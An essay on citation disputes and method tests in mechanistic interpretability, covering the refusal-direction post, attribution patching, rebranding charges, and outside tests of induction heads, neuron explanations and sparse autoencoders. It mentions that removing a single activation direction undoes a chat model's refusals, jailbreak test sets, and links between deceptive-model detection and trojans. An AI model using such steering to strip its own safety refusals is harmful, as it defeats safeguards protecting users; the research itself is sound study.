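In April 2024 a group that included Andy Arditi and Neel Nanda reported on the forum that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely determines whether it refuses harmful requests. The post ended with a section called "Citing this work" but had no related work section. It mentioned some earlier research, though not representation engineering.

Zou replied, in a response Hendrycks relayed in the comments, that a section of their paper "shows exactly this" and that a demonstration in the paper's code repository showed it too. The post's authors agreed that Zou's paper had inspired them but considered their work "quite distinct". They had read the section closely before writing anything and thought it reported a different result. Zou's team had made one model refuse harmful requests more reliably, whereas the post's main finding concerned the opposite effect.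 The demonstration did cover the opposite effect, but with one prompt on one model, and the post's authors hadn't known it existed.

Zou's side became angrier and said they considered it highly unusual not to mention such similar work. They wrote in a comment that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments is generally considered "plagiarism or citation misconduct", though they acknowledged that norms for a blog post are weaker. They pointed out that the paper had been public for over six months and that people on the two teams had talked about it months before. Readers soon voted the comment down to −18, which Zou's side saw as retaliation.

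An update to the post on 29 April added a related work section that cited representation engineering and many other papers. It also removed the "Citing this work" section, to make clear that the post was an informal write-up and not an academic paper. One author apologised for overlooking the related work and took responsibility. The authors said they had always meant to include a related work section in the eventual paper, and they continued to deny that their results were the same as Zou's. Meanwhile, Nanda had agreed on Twitter that the earlier paper was highly relevant and said he would cite it, and Hendrycks wrote that a fair citation would resolve the matter.

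Arditi's group was right to deny that the results were the same. A demonstration on one prompt shows that an effect is possible, but not that it holds for other requests or models, or that the model still works properly afterwards. A commenter outside the group, who had published an earlier forum post on the same problem, thought the new post went beyond both their own work and Zou's. Zou's side answered that Zou's paper had already covered several of the supposed advances. The commenter agreed that the paper had looked at many of them in some setting, but asked whether it had done so for this problem, which they knew from experience to be difficult.

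But Arditi's group was wrong not to cite the paper, as they later admitted. They had read the relevant section, taken inspiration from it and decided that their findings were different. Readers needed to know about that decision to judge it for themselves. The group corrected their post before the end of the month. Redwood Research, which had made the same mistake with Geiger's work, left its post uncorrected for years.

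Edits can make an argument like this hard to reconstruct. After the authors had replied to Zou's first comment, someone added the sentence "This should be cited" to it without marking the change. To later readers, the authors seemed to be refusing a polite request. They were actually answering a claim that their work was a duplicate, and they posted a note to explain this. Authors can fix a citation on a forum in minutes, but critics can also change their comments after the authors have replied.

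The work appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which reports the effect in 13 openly available chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, February 2026) qualified the single-direction account. It reports that models have different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as declining a harmful request and declining one that lacks necessary information. Steering along any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, which helps explain why one direction had seemed to be enough. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

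### What citations a forum post owes

Both threads turned into arguments about what kind of publication a forum post is. In 2023 one commenter compared posting on LessWrong to submitting a paper to a journal, with readers acting as referees who point out what is missing so the author can fix it. Another thought it silly to hold posts to a journal's standard, since LessWrong is a forum and people should be able to publish there with less effort. Habryka added that comments are a good place to point out related work, and that Hendrycks's own papers often gave each earlier work about half a sentence.

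Hendrycks replied that the depth of a comparison should depend on how similar the works are. If the main difference between two methods is that one changes weights and the other changes activations, he wanted a longer discussion or, preferably, experiments. He also thought such norms matter more as a field gets crowded, because nobody can read everything. He said there had been less to compare with when he worked on topics before they became popular.

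The draft view fits both disputes, since in each case someone pointed out a gap and the authors filled it. ACL's rules on preprints wouldn't have been much stricter with Turner's group, who had in fact cited Ilharco's group. But a journal doesn't publish a submission until the referees have finished. Kwa and many others read the first version of Turner's post, and few of them probably went back to check whether the related work section had changed. The commenter who proposed the comparison saw part of this problem. They thought LessWrong lacked a good way to mark finished work, although its annual selection of the best posts came close.

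By 2024 Hendrycks had accepted a version of the draft view, writing that leaving out the citation was not a big deal if LessWrong is a place for rough drafts, where errors will happen. But the refusal post had invited readers to cite it, and he thought authors shouldn't expect others to treat their post as related work when they haven't covered related work themselves. This seems right, and it's easy to follow. Authors should say whose results they build on before seeking credit for their own, but they can still post a rough note for comments without a literature review.

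Arditi's group accepted the rule in practice by removing the citation section, but that didn't settle who deserved credit. Anyone could still cite the post, and its date still showed when the group had reported the finding. The commenter with the earlier post on the same problem believed it was the first work to use this approach on refusal, but said that it damaged the model's writing too much to be useful. If the first dated note gets the credit, that post might have a stronger claim than both Zou's paper and Arditi's.

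In both disputes, Hendrycks warned against awarding priority for work short of a full paper. In 2023 a commenter pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October 2022, two months before Ilharco's preprint. Hendrycks answered that a paper takes months to write, and that researchers usually count from the day a full-length paper appears on arXiv. Otherwise, he argued, everyone would rush out fragments before doing careful work. In the refusal thread he called this a "race to the bottom", in which it would make sense to post daily research notes just to claim priority.

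Neither thread offers evidence that people were already doing this, though the incentive is real. Turner's post was long and careful, and Arditi's group had a full paper in preparation. But under Hendrycks's rule, someone who freely shares an early result gets no credit if a faster writer turns it into a paper, which would discourage the openness that makes forums useful. A better compromise might be to cite early notes for what they showed and to credit whoever tested a result properly with establishing it.

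Informal review also depends on critics who are willing to keep raising objections. Hendrycks apologised in the first thread for always being the one to apply academic pressure, and complained in the second that people ganged up on him whenever he did. The critic who objected to Turner's framing thought that other experts had given up, largely because of responses like the ones Hendrycks received. Some of the hostility in 2024 was a reaction to the word "plagiarism", which would provoke people anywhere. In 2023, however, he only asked for a longer related work section, and a moderator disputed his count of the references.

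## Attribution patching and the charge of rebranding

Belinkov and Hendrycks objected to missing citations in particular works. Other critics accuse mechanistic interpretability as a whole of presenting old methods under new names, and they can point to the field's name as evidence. Chris Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to separate his work from saliency maps. Later, at Anthropic, he was on a team that worked on a technique with almost the same formula as a common saliency method.

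### Where the name came from

Olah explained his choice in two 2024 tweets, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint. Around 2018, many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such colleagues to realise that he was doing something quite different and to give it a second look.

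The word was therefore partly advertising from the start, as Olah admits, but it was also accurate. A saliency map for a photo of a dog might show that the network relied on the ears. Olah's group was tracing how neurons that detect lines feed into neurons that detect curves, which a saliency map doesn't show.

Since then the word has spread well beyond that project. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in current use:

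- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research explains a network's behaviour by finding causal mechanisms inside it.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a network's internals, such as its weights or activations.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever the MI community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

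Giulianelli's 2018 experiment on a language model's hidden states was mechanistic in the narrow technical sense but not in the narrow cultural one. A MATS student who lists the texts that activate each sparse autoencoder feature, and never intervenes on the model, is doing work that is mechanistic only in the cultural sense. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network". Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which an explanation has to cover the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads would fail this test, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

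Whether "rebranding" is a fair word depends a lot on what the critic means by "mechanistic interpretability." Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the term described something new when it referred to circuit analysis of image networks. But it is also used for any study of a language model's internals, and that broader meaning covers work NLP researchers had been publishing since 2016.

### A saliency formula inside the network

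Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component the researcher wants to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. That is too many to patch one at a time.

Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once. He had begun the project at Anthropic with Olah and three other colleagues. Call the activation in the corrupted run $a$, the activation in the clean run $a'$, and the score $m$. The estimate is

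$$m(a')-m(a)\approx(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The last factor is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as the activation moves slightly away from its value in the corrupted run. Standard software computes it for every activation in a single backward pass. The method therefore takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda estimated that the method would be about 30,000 times faster than real patching for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

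Gradient-times-input, a standard saliency method, scores a pixel or word $x$ as

$$x\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}$$

This estimates how much the score would fall if $x$ became zero. Apart from the sign, it is Nanda's formula with the activation replaced by the input and the value from the other run replaced by zero.

Nanda's post also suggests a method closer to gradient-times-input, which he calls attention attribution. It drops the second prompt and multiplies each attention weight, which controls how much one position in the text takes from another, by its own gradient. Mathematically, this is gradient-times-input applied to attention weights instead of pixels. Nanda describes it as a linear approximation to setting the weight to zero. He calls it "pretty janky" but likes that it works on any text, without a matching corrupted prompt.

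Attribution patching and gradient-times-input also make the same kind of error, because both use the gradient at the starting point even though it can change as the activation changes. Suppose the score is $a^2$, so the gradient is $2a$. If patching moves $a$ from 1 to 3, attribution patching estimates a change of $2\times2=4$, but the true change is $9-1=8$. At $a=3$, gradient-times-input gives $3\times6=18$, although setting $a$ to zero would lower the score by only 9.

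Saliency researchers already had a remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path between the two values. In the example, the gradient rises steadily from 2 to 6, so its average is 4, and $4\times2$ gives the correct 8. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this idea to patching in 2024. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a version that takes gradients at the midpoint of each step along the path, which is more accurate than taking them at the ends and requires no extra computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead keeps the starting gradient and adds a correction for curvature, which it finds to be the main source of error. For $a^2$, this correction adds exactly the missing 4.

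A more serious error arises when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, and patching moves $a$ from 10 to −10. The score falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but the curve is nearly flat at 10, so the formula predicts a fall of only about 0.0009. Attention weights level off in much the same way, and Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses many important components for this reason. Their improved version, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. A saliency map has the same weakness, because when a network gives one answer a probability near 1, a small change in any pixel may barely affect the output.

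Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, which occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancel. For example, a component might raise the score by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If attribution patching overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it estimates the total as 0.1. AtP* reduces this risk by recomputing the estimate with the gradient through each layer blocked in turn, then averaging the absolute values of the results.

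### What patching adds to saliency

Mathematically, attribution patching is a saliency method, but it differs from others in what researchers apply it to and how they use the results. A saliency map of the prompt about John, Mary and the milk can show that the second "John" matters, while attribution patching can suggest which attention head carries that information, and at which word.

Attribution patching also benefits from its second prompt. Gradient-times-input compares an image with one in which a pixel is zero, which may not resemble anything in the network's training data. Attribution patching compares two nearly identical prompts, so whatever they have in common cancels out. Nanda acknowledged that attention attribution loses this advantage. It also picks up heads that help the model predict that a name comes next, even if they don't affect which name.

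The biggest difference is that Nanda treated the estimate as a guide to further experiments. He recommended finding the components with the largest estimates and checking them by real patching, or testing the resulting explanation by causal scrubbing. Kramár and colleagues built their procedure around such a check. An overestimate wastes only one run, but a component whose estimate is far too low may never be checked, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on what they could have missed. Someone with a saliency map could also blank out pixels and see whether the output changes, so the difference is partly in how researchers habitually use the two methods.

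The check is necessary because the estimates can be poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimates for the connections between components with the results of real patching. The correlation was weak ($R^2$ = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. Their method for finding circuits relies on these estimates, yet it outperformed the existing ones. It could work with inaccurate estimates because it only needed their order to be roughly right. Kramár and colleagues also reported good results, on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and they too judged the ranking of the effects rather than their size.

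Even the ranking can be wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and in one of them found no significant correlation between the estimates and real patching ($r=0.089$). In one test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the estimates' error to four components. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed whether the approximation is adequate as an open problem, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) claims only a partial answer.

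### What the 2023 post cited

Nanda published the post on his own site and on the Alignment Forum. In its related-work section, which he called brief and incomplete, he names Vig's study of gender bias as the earliest work he had seen that resembled activation patching. This improves on his 2022 glossary, which credited the technique to Meng. He also mentions causal scrubbing, but not Geiger's group.

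Nanda also credited earlier saliency research. He wrote that there was "a bunch of work" on using gradients to attribute a score to a model's internals, and named integrated gradients as his favourite. He cited *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an earlier Distill article, for applying attribution to hidden activations, but said he had not come across anything that used gradients to approximate patching.

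A year later, Kramár and colleagues, who include Nanda, listed three earlier papers, from 2016, 2017 and 2019, that had used similar formulas for pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting the parts that contribute least. Estimating how deleting a unit changes the score is almost the same problem as estimating the effect of a patch. They also credited a 2021 paper by De Cao and colleagues with using a similar formula to find causally important parts of a model for interpretability. That paper was published in 2022 at BlackboxNLP, the main academic workshop on Nanda's subject, so he could have found it in the proceedings. But it may not be a very close match, because Kramár and colleagues elsewhere describe its approach as learning which components to mask.

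The omission was fairly minor. Nanda told readers that the gradient method was old and that he thought its use for patching was new, and none of the critics discussed here has produced an earlier paper that estimates the effect of swapping in an activation from a second, contrasting prompt. A reviewer who knew the pruning literature would have asked for a paragraph on it, and the 2024 paper included one. The post's date is unclear, since Kramár and colleagues give 2022 and Saphra and Wiegreffe give 2023.

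### Casper's longer list

In the 2023 post that included his complaint about entanglement, Stephen Casper argued more broadly that safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of research. He had often heard them advise beginners to start a project without reading much first. He had also heard them divide the field into "mechanistic" and, somewhat pejoratively, "traditional" interpretability.

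Casper pointed out that, of the 21 subsections on methods in an interpretability survey he had co-written, one covered circuits and only four drew significantly on work by the safety community. This is a good argument for reading more widely, since someone who read only the forums would have missed most of the field. But it isn't evidence that anyone reinvented anything, because a small community can work on four topics out of 21 and still cite all its predecessors.

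One of Casper's stronger examples is contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method by Burns and colleagues that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. It trains on pairs of contrasting statements without labels marking which one is true. Casper pointed out that the resulting classifier is a probe, and that others had already trained probes without labels by 2021. The paper did call it a probe, but it didn't discuss the probing literature. Casper considered the approach promising and described his objections to its name as nitpicks, but the missing literature is a fair complaint, because NLP researchers had spent years learning how probes can mislead and those lessons applied directly to the new method.

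Casper was less convincing when he compared mechanistic interpretability to program synthesis, the automatic generation of computer programs. A researcher who wants to explain a network has to propose a program that it might be running and then test the proposal. Casper argued that proposing the program is the hard part, and that the program synthesis literature had already explored why. One commenter thought the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word. Another noted that by this standard almost any scientific model is a program, including the equations astronomers use for the movements of the stars.

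The commenters were right, because two fields can face a similar problem without using the same method. Still, Casper named existing techniques that mechanistic interpretability researchers might have found useful, such as extracting decision trees from neural networks.

He also argued that detecting a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a harmful behaviour that an attacker hides in a network by tampering with its training data. A commenter called this a big stretch, arguing that deception has no equally clear signature and depends on how one judges the model's reasoning. Casper acknowledged that many safety researchers already knew of the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans, and he didn't present this as a serious blind spot.

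### The complaints on Twitter and after

Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint several shorter complaints. In 2023 Andreas wrote sarcastically that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon complained that a group of language-model researchers don't engage with the ACL literature, but he partly blamed ACL policies that made it harder for junior researchers to post preprints. In 2024 Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic interpretability community rediscover known facts about the geometry of representations, and recommended an earlier paper "to skip some steps".

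Saphra and Wiegreffe's main text quotes only the words "not new" from a tweet by Yoav Artzi, which makes his remark look harsher than it is. In the full tweet, Artzi says that a result reminds him of an example in a 2014 paper on word meaning, that current language models probably do the same thing much better, and that the ability itself is "likely not new". He is commenting on what models can do and does not accuse anyone of copying a method.

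These tweets are good evidence that NLP researchers were frustrated. As reprinted, they seldom identify the work they criticise, so they can't be used to judge how similar any two methods were. Belinkov's complaint about representation engineering is more useful because it was about a specific paper.

*Why mechanistic?*, a 2025 blog post, repeats the charge that interpretability for language models had been "rebranded", although similar work was already under way, almost entirely in academia. But it also faults the older focus on inputs and outputs. A saliency map can single out part of an image without showing what in that part mattered, so the map itself still needs explaining. Olah had much the same reason for looking inside the network.

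A forum commenter made a sharper version of the argument in 2025. They found it questionable that Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his research from methods with known weaknesses, since mechanistic methods kept failing in the same ways. They thought the disappointing results of sparse dictionaries had been predictable, and asked why the community ignored most outside research.

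Attribution patching partly supports this commenter. It uses the formula of a saliency method and so has the same weaknesses, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it as evidence that the field has given up its original aim of being distinct from saliency methods. But Nanda warned readers about those weaknesses. He wrote that the approximation works well for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as everything a layer passes to the next. He also invited others to find cases where it fails, and several later papers found some.

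### The replies

Some readers defended reinventing and reframing ideas. One strongly downvoted Casper's post because they thought both were valuable. They argued that people don't see every consequence of what they know, so describing an old idea in a new way can reveal something they had missed. They also argued that working an idea out for oneself teaches a general way of solving problems, which reading the answer does not. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but saw no sign that it had been in his examples.

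Attribution patching is a better example for this reader than any that Casper discussed. The pruning researchers had used this kind of formula to decide what to delete, and the saliency researchers had used it to draw maps. Nanda thought of a patch as a small change to an activation, which turned the formula into a quick way of choosing experiments. This new way of thinking justifies a new name much better than it justifies missing references, because someone can describe an old idea in a new way and still cite it.

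The commenter who had told Casper that researchers often work on one idea under several names saw this as normal, and thought that the groups' slightly different perspectives can help both. They added that academics joke about somebody always grumbling about not being cited, and that with hindsight one can find precedents for almost any paper. They agreed that it would be different, and bad, if a group were cut off from everyone else and wasted effort as a result. But they wanted Casper to prove with specific examples that this was happening, since his general points would apply equally well to a healthy field.

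That is a reasonable demand, and the commenter was right that Casper's post didn't fully meet it. Redwood's causal scrubbing post would have been a better example, because it omitted Geiger's work and so gave readers the wrong history of the method.

Kästner and Crook (2024) offer a more ambitious defence, from philosophy, in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that most explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers choose a method to suit each situation. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant which change to the application would have led to a loan. This can be just what the applicant needs, but it doesn't explain how the system works as a whole or how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

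They say mechanistic interpretability studies a network as a biologist studies an organism. Their example is the work of Olah's group on curve detectors in an image network. The group generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the weights back towards the input. It then used artificial images to show that the neurons did not respond only to certain curved objects. Finally, it set the weights of a new network by hand according to its explanation, and this network responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. Neither a single saliency map nor an unconnected set of them would have led to that explanation.

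Kästner and Crook write that the field is distinctive for how it combines methods with scientific reasoning in a systematic search, "not the methods it uses." If they are right, the project could be new even if all its methods are old. Attribution patching is a good example. Used only to produce an attribution map, it is one more saliency method, but used as the first step towards a tested explanation, it is part of a different kind of project.

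However, Kästner and Crook defend a way of doing research, while the academics are complaining about who did it first. Kästner and Crook contrast mechanistic research with explainable AI tools, not with NLP interpretability. They also count Geiger's causal abstraction, which came from academics, among the most promising mechanistic approaches. Their main example concerns image recognition, not language. By their definition, some NLP researchers were doing mechanistic interpretability before the MI community turned to language.

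### Same method, missing citation, bad intent

People who call a method rebranded may mean that it is the same as an older one, that its authors failed to cite the older one, or that they meant to mislead. Each claim can be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The easiest way to show that two methods are the same is to write both down and turn one into the other by substitution. Attention attribution can be turned into gradient-times-input this way, and so can attribution patching once the second prompt replaces zero as the baseline. Activation patching is the same operation as the interventions of Vig's and Geiger's groups. Program synthesis and trojan detection don't come close to passing this test. The charge of rebranding is therefore strong for several techniques but weak for the field as a whole.

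The claim that citations are missing needs the least interpretation, because the public record shows what each work cited. It is true of contrast-consistent search and, more seriously, of causal scrubbing. It is only partly true of attribution patching, since Nanda cited earlier gradient-based work but missed the pruning papers.

The critics offer almost no evidence of an intent to mislead, such as a draft from which somebody had removed a citation or a message about choosing a name to hide a source. Redwood's team said they had forgotten a citation, which is careless but not evidence of a plan. Nanda put "attribution" in the name of his technique, and someone trying to disguise a saliency method would have avoided that word because it is the usual term for what such methods do. He also says near the top of the post that the technique uses gradients to approximate an existing one. Olah did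 want his word to change people's minds, but in 2020 it described work that was different.

Researchers can benefit from a label even if nobody intends to deceive. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability (MI), and they quote a Cornell Tech professor who found that it was overwhelmingly the area that most excited prospective PhD students. If rebranding means giving existing work a more fashionable name, some of the clearest examples in their history come from academics. In their lightly humorous account, NLP researchers began using the term for their own work, partly to signal that they were engaging with the MI community and partly to attract students and funding.

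## How self-published results fared under outside tests

Whether a method works is a separate question from whether it is new. Outside researchers have tested three of the best-known self-published claims about language models, which concern induction heads, GPT-4's explanations of single neurons, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size, but they had only correlational evidence for large models. A more direct test is to remove the heads from a larger model and see what it can no longer do.

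In 2024, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova tested the role of induction heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B, two openly released models. They switched off the few percent of heads that behaved most like induction heads, then gave the models few-shot prompts, which show several solved examples before the question. On abstract pattern tasks, performance fell by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing. On ordinary language tasks, the models with those heads off did little better with examples than without them.

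In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of a word and copies what followed it. That doesn't work for the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", because "fast" hasn't appeared before. Some other component has to identify the task as giving opposites, and function vector heads carry that sort of information. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot performance depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in the larger models.

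Some heads act as both induction heads and function vector heads, so removing induction heads may also remove function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept these heads, removing the other induction heads had much less effect. This overlap may explain part of Crosbie and Shutova's result. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, so induction heads may still be an important stage in how a model learns to use examples.

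Induction heads exist and copy patterns, but the claim that they account for most in-context learning in large models has not held up for few-shot tasks. This doesn't strictly refute the claim, because Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, which gives induction heads plenty to copy. Olsson and colleagues had given their lowest evidence grades to the part of the claim that fared worst.

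### GPT-4's explanations of neurons

In May 2023 OpenAI published a web article in which GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was given texts that activated a neuron and described what the texts had in common. A model then used only this description to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of other text. The explanation's score depended on how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the OpenAI team said most scored poorly.

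In a paper at BlackboxNLP later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the explanations. Four of the paper's five authors, including Atticus Geiger, later worked on the largest test of SAEs described below. Huang and colleagues treated each explanation as two claims. The first is that the neuron is active on all texts that mention the concept and on no others. Suppose GPT-4's explanation is that a neuron responds to capital cities. If the neuron is active on only 60 of 100 sentences that mention a capital, and on 40 of 100 that don't, the explanation is poor, even if the neuron's strongest activations all come from sentences about capitals.

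The second claim is that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept, in which case changing the neuron's activation should change how the model handles capital cities. Huang and colleagues found high error rates when they tested the first claim, even for the explanations in which GPT-4 had the most confidence. They found little or no causal effect when they tested the second.

The errors on the first claim are more serious than the causal result, because the article's purpose was to describe when a neuron is active. OpenAI's team had said that its explanations covered what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does to the output. One neuron among 307,200 may also have little effect because others carry the same information.

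The scoring method nevertheless became popular. Researchers who had moved from neurons to SAE features needed a way to judge thousands of features without reading examples of each one. They had language models explain the features and then scored the explanations, a process they call automated interpretability.

### What Anthropic claimed for sparse autoencoders

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues presented the features their sparse autoencoder learned as better units of analysis than neurons and as a path towards breaking complex networks into understandable parts.

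In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when they increased its activation, Claude brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. They also found features connected with deception, bias and insecure code, but warned that their list was far from complete and that finding such features didn't show that Claude was dangerous.

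These articles claim that the features are meaningful parts of what the model represents, and that they help people detect or change what a model does. The first claim is hard to test because nobody has a list of the true parts. Researchers can test the second by comparing SAEs with other methods.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran such a competition in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark from Stanford. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its openly available Gemma 2 models. They used two layers from the 2-billion-parameter model and two from the 9-billion-parameter model. Each concept had 144 training texts. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model to be steered wrote the other half. The test texts included traps that used a word in the wrong sense, such as "bank" in a text about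 rivers when the concept was finance.

The first task was to detect the concept from the model's activations. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The second task was to steer the model to include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any rating is low, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

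The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, the Stanford team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
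| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This is essentially Turner's "Love" minus "Hate" subtraction with 72 texts on each side, so a simple method popular on the forums beat one that needs much more compute. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt worked far better than either.

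The two SAE rows suggest why detection went badly. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick a feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries usually contained a useful feature, but its published label often failed to identify it. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels are part of the problem, because automated labelling tends to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. This weakness carried over from the method OpenAI had applied to neurons. Better labels might not improve steering, though, since the features chosen with the training texts steered slightly worse.

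The detection task may also have been too easy. A classifier that used only word counts, not the model's internals, scored 0.914, so the vocabulary of the generated texts probably revealed many of the concepts. The comparison also favours methods that learn from labelled examples, whereas SAEs are meant for finding concepts that nobody has labelled yet. The Stanford team had an interest in the outcome because they were introducing ReFT-r1, but even without ReFT-r1 in the comparison, the SAEs would have lost to difference in means and prompting.

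### Probes with little or bad data

A defender of SAEs could reply that an advantage is least likely to appear on a clean, balanced set of examples. When data is scarce or misleading, a classifier built from a few meaningful features might pick up less noise than one that uses the whole activation.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as one on whether a headline had made the front page. They imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of classifier, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. They asked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options would improve this practitioner's results.

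Under normal conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall. An extra option can hurt performance because the method that looks best on the validation data isn't always best on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the balance between the classes. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. They also compared a single SAE classifier with ordinary logistic regression in two other conditions. In one, they flipped up to half of the training labels. In the other, they tested the classifiers on text that differed from the training data, such as text in another language. The SAE classifier did worse on average in both.

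One of these tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". The SAE classifier used eight features, including one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved performance on the altered text by 0.024, so irrelevant features explained part of the problem on this task. Pruning features this way didn't help on every task.

In a forum post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team wrote that they had really wanted SAEs to win and had been "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". Each time, the advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

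### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Two of Kantamneni's co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote a DeepMind forum post from March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had worked a lot on SAEs and wanted to know whether they were useful for anything that people outside interpretability would care about. They tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. The test requests came from different sources than the training data and included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that the classifiers had not seen. They also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to write a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it.

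An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests (0.5 is chance). A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. The team then trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. They also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It scored 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests, or 0.039 lower with the improved SAEs, so the SAEs lost some of the relevant information.

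SAEs did help the team find flaws in its dataset. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It could tell them apart because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. The cleaning also helped the linear probe, so the final scores slightly understate how useful the SAEs were. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar dataset flaws without using SAEs.

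### Random networks and random dictionaries

Other tests re-examined the claim that the features are meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, then trained SAEs on these networks, which had learned nothing about language. They had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE, then checked whether the explanations could be used to identify the words that activated each feature.

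In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random and trained networks overlapped. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the scores dropped almost to chance. This makes sense because, without this noise, a random network still responds consistently to each word. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "whale" in its activations, and the explanation "the word whale" will score very well.

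The features themselves differed. In the trained network, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of words, as expected if they were becoming more abstract, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. SAEs were therefore finding something that training had produced, but the usual scores didn't measure it.

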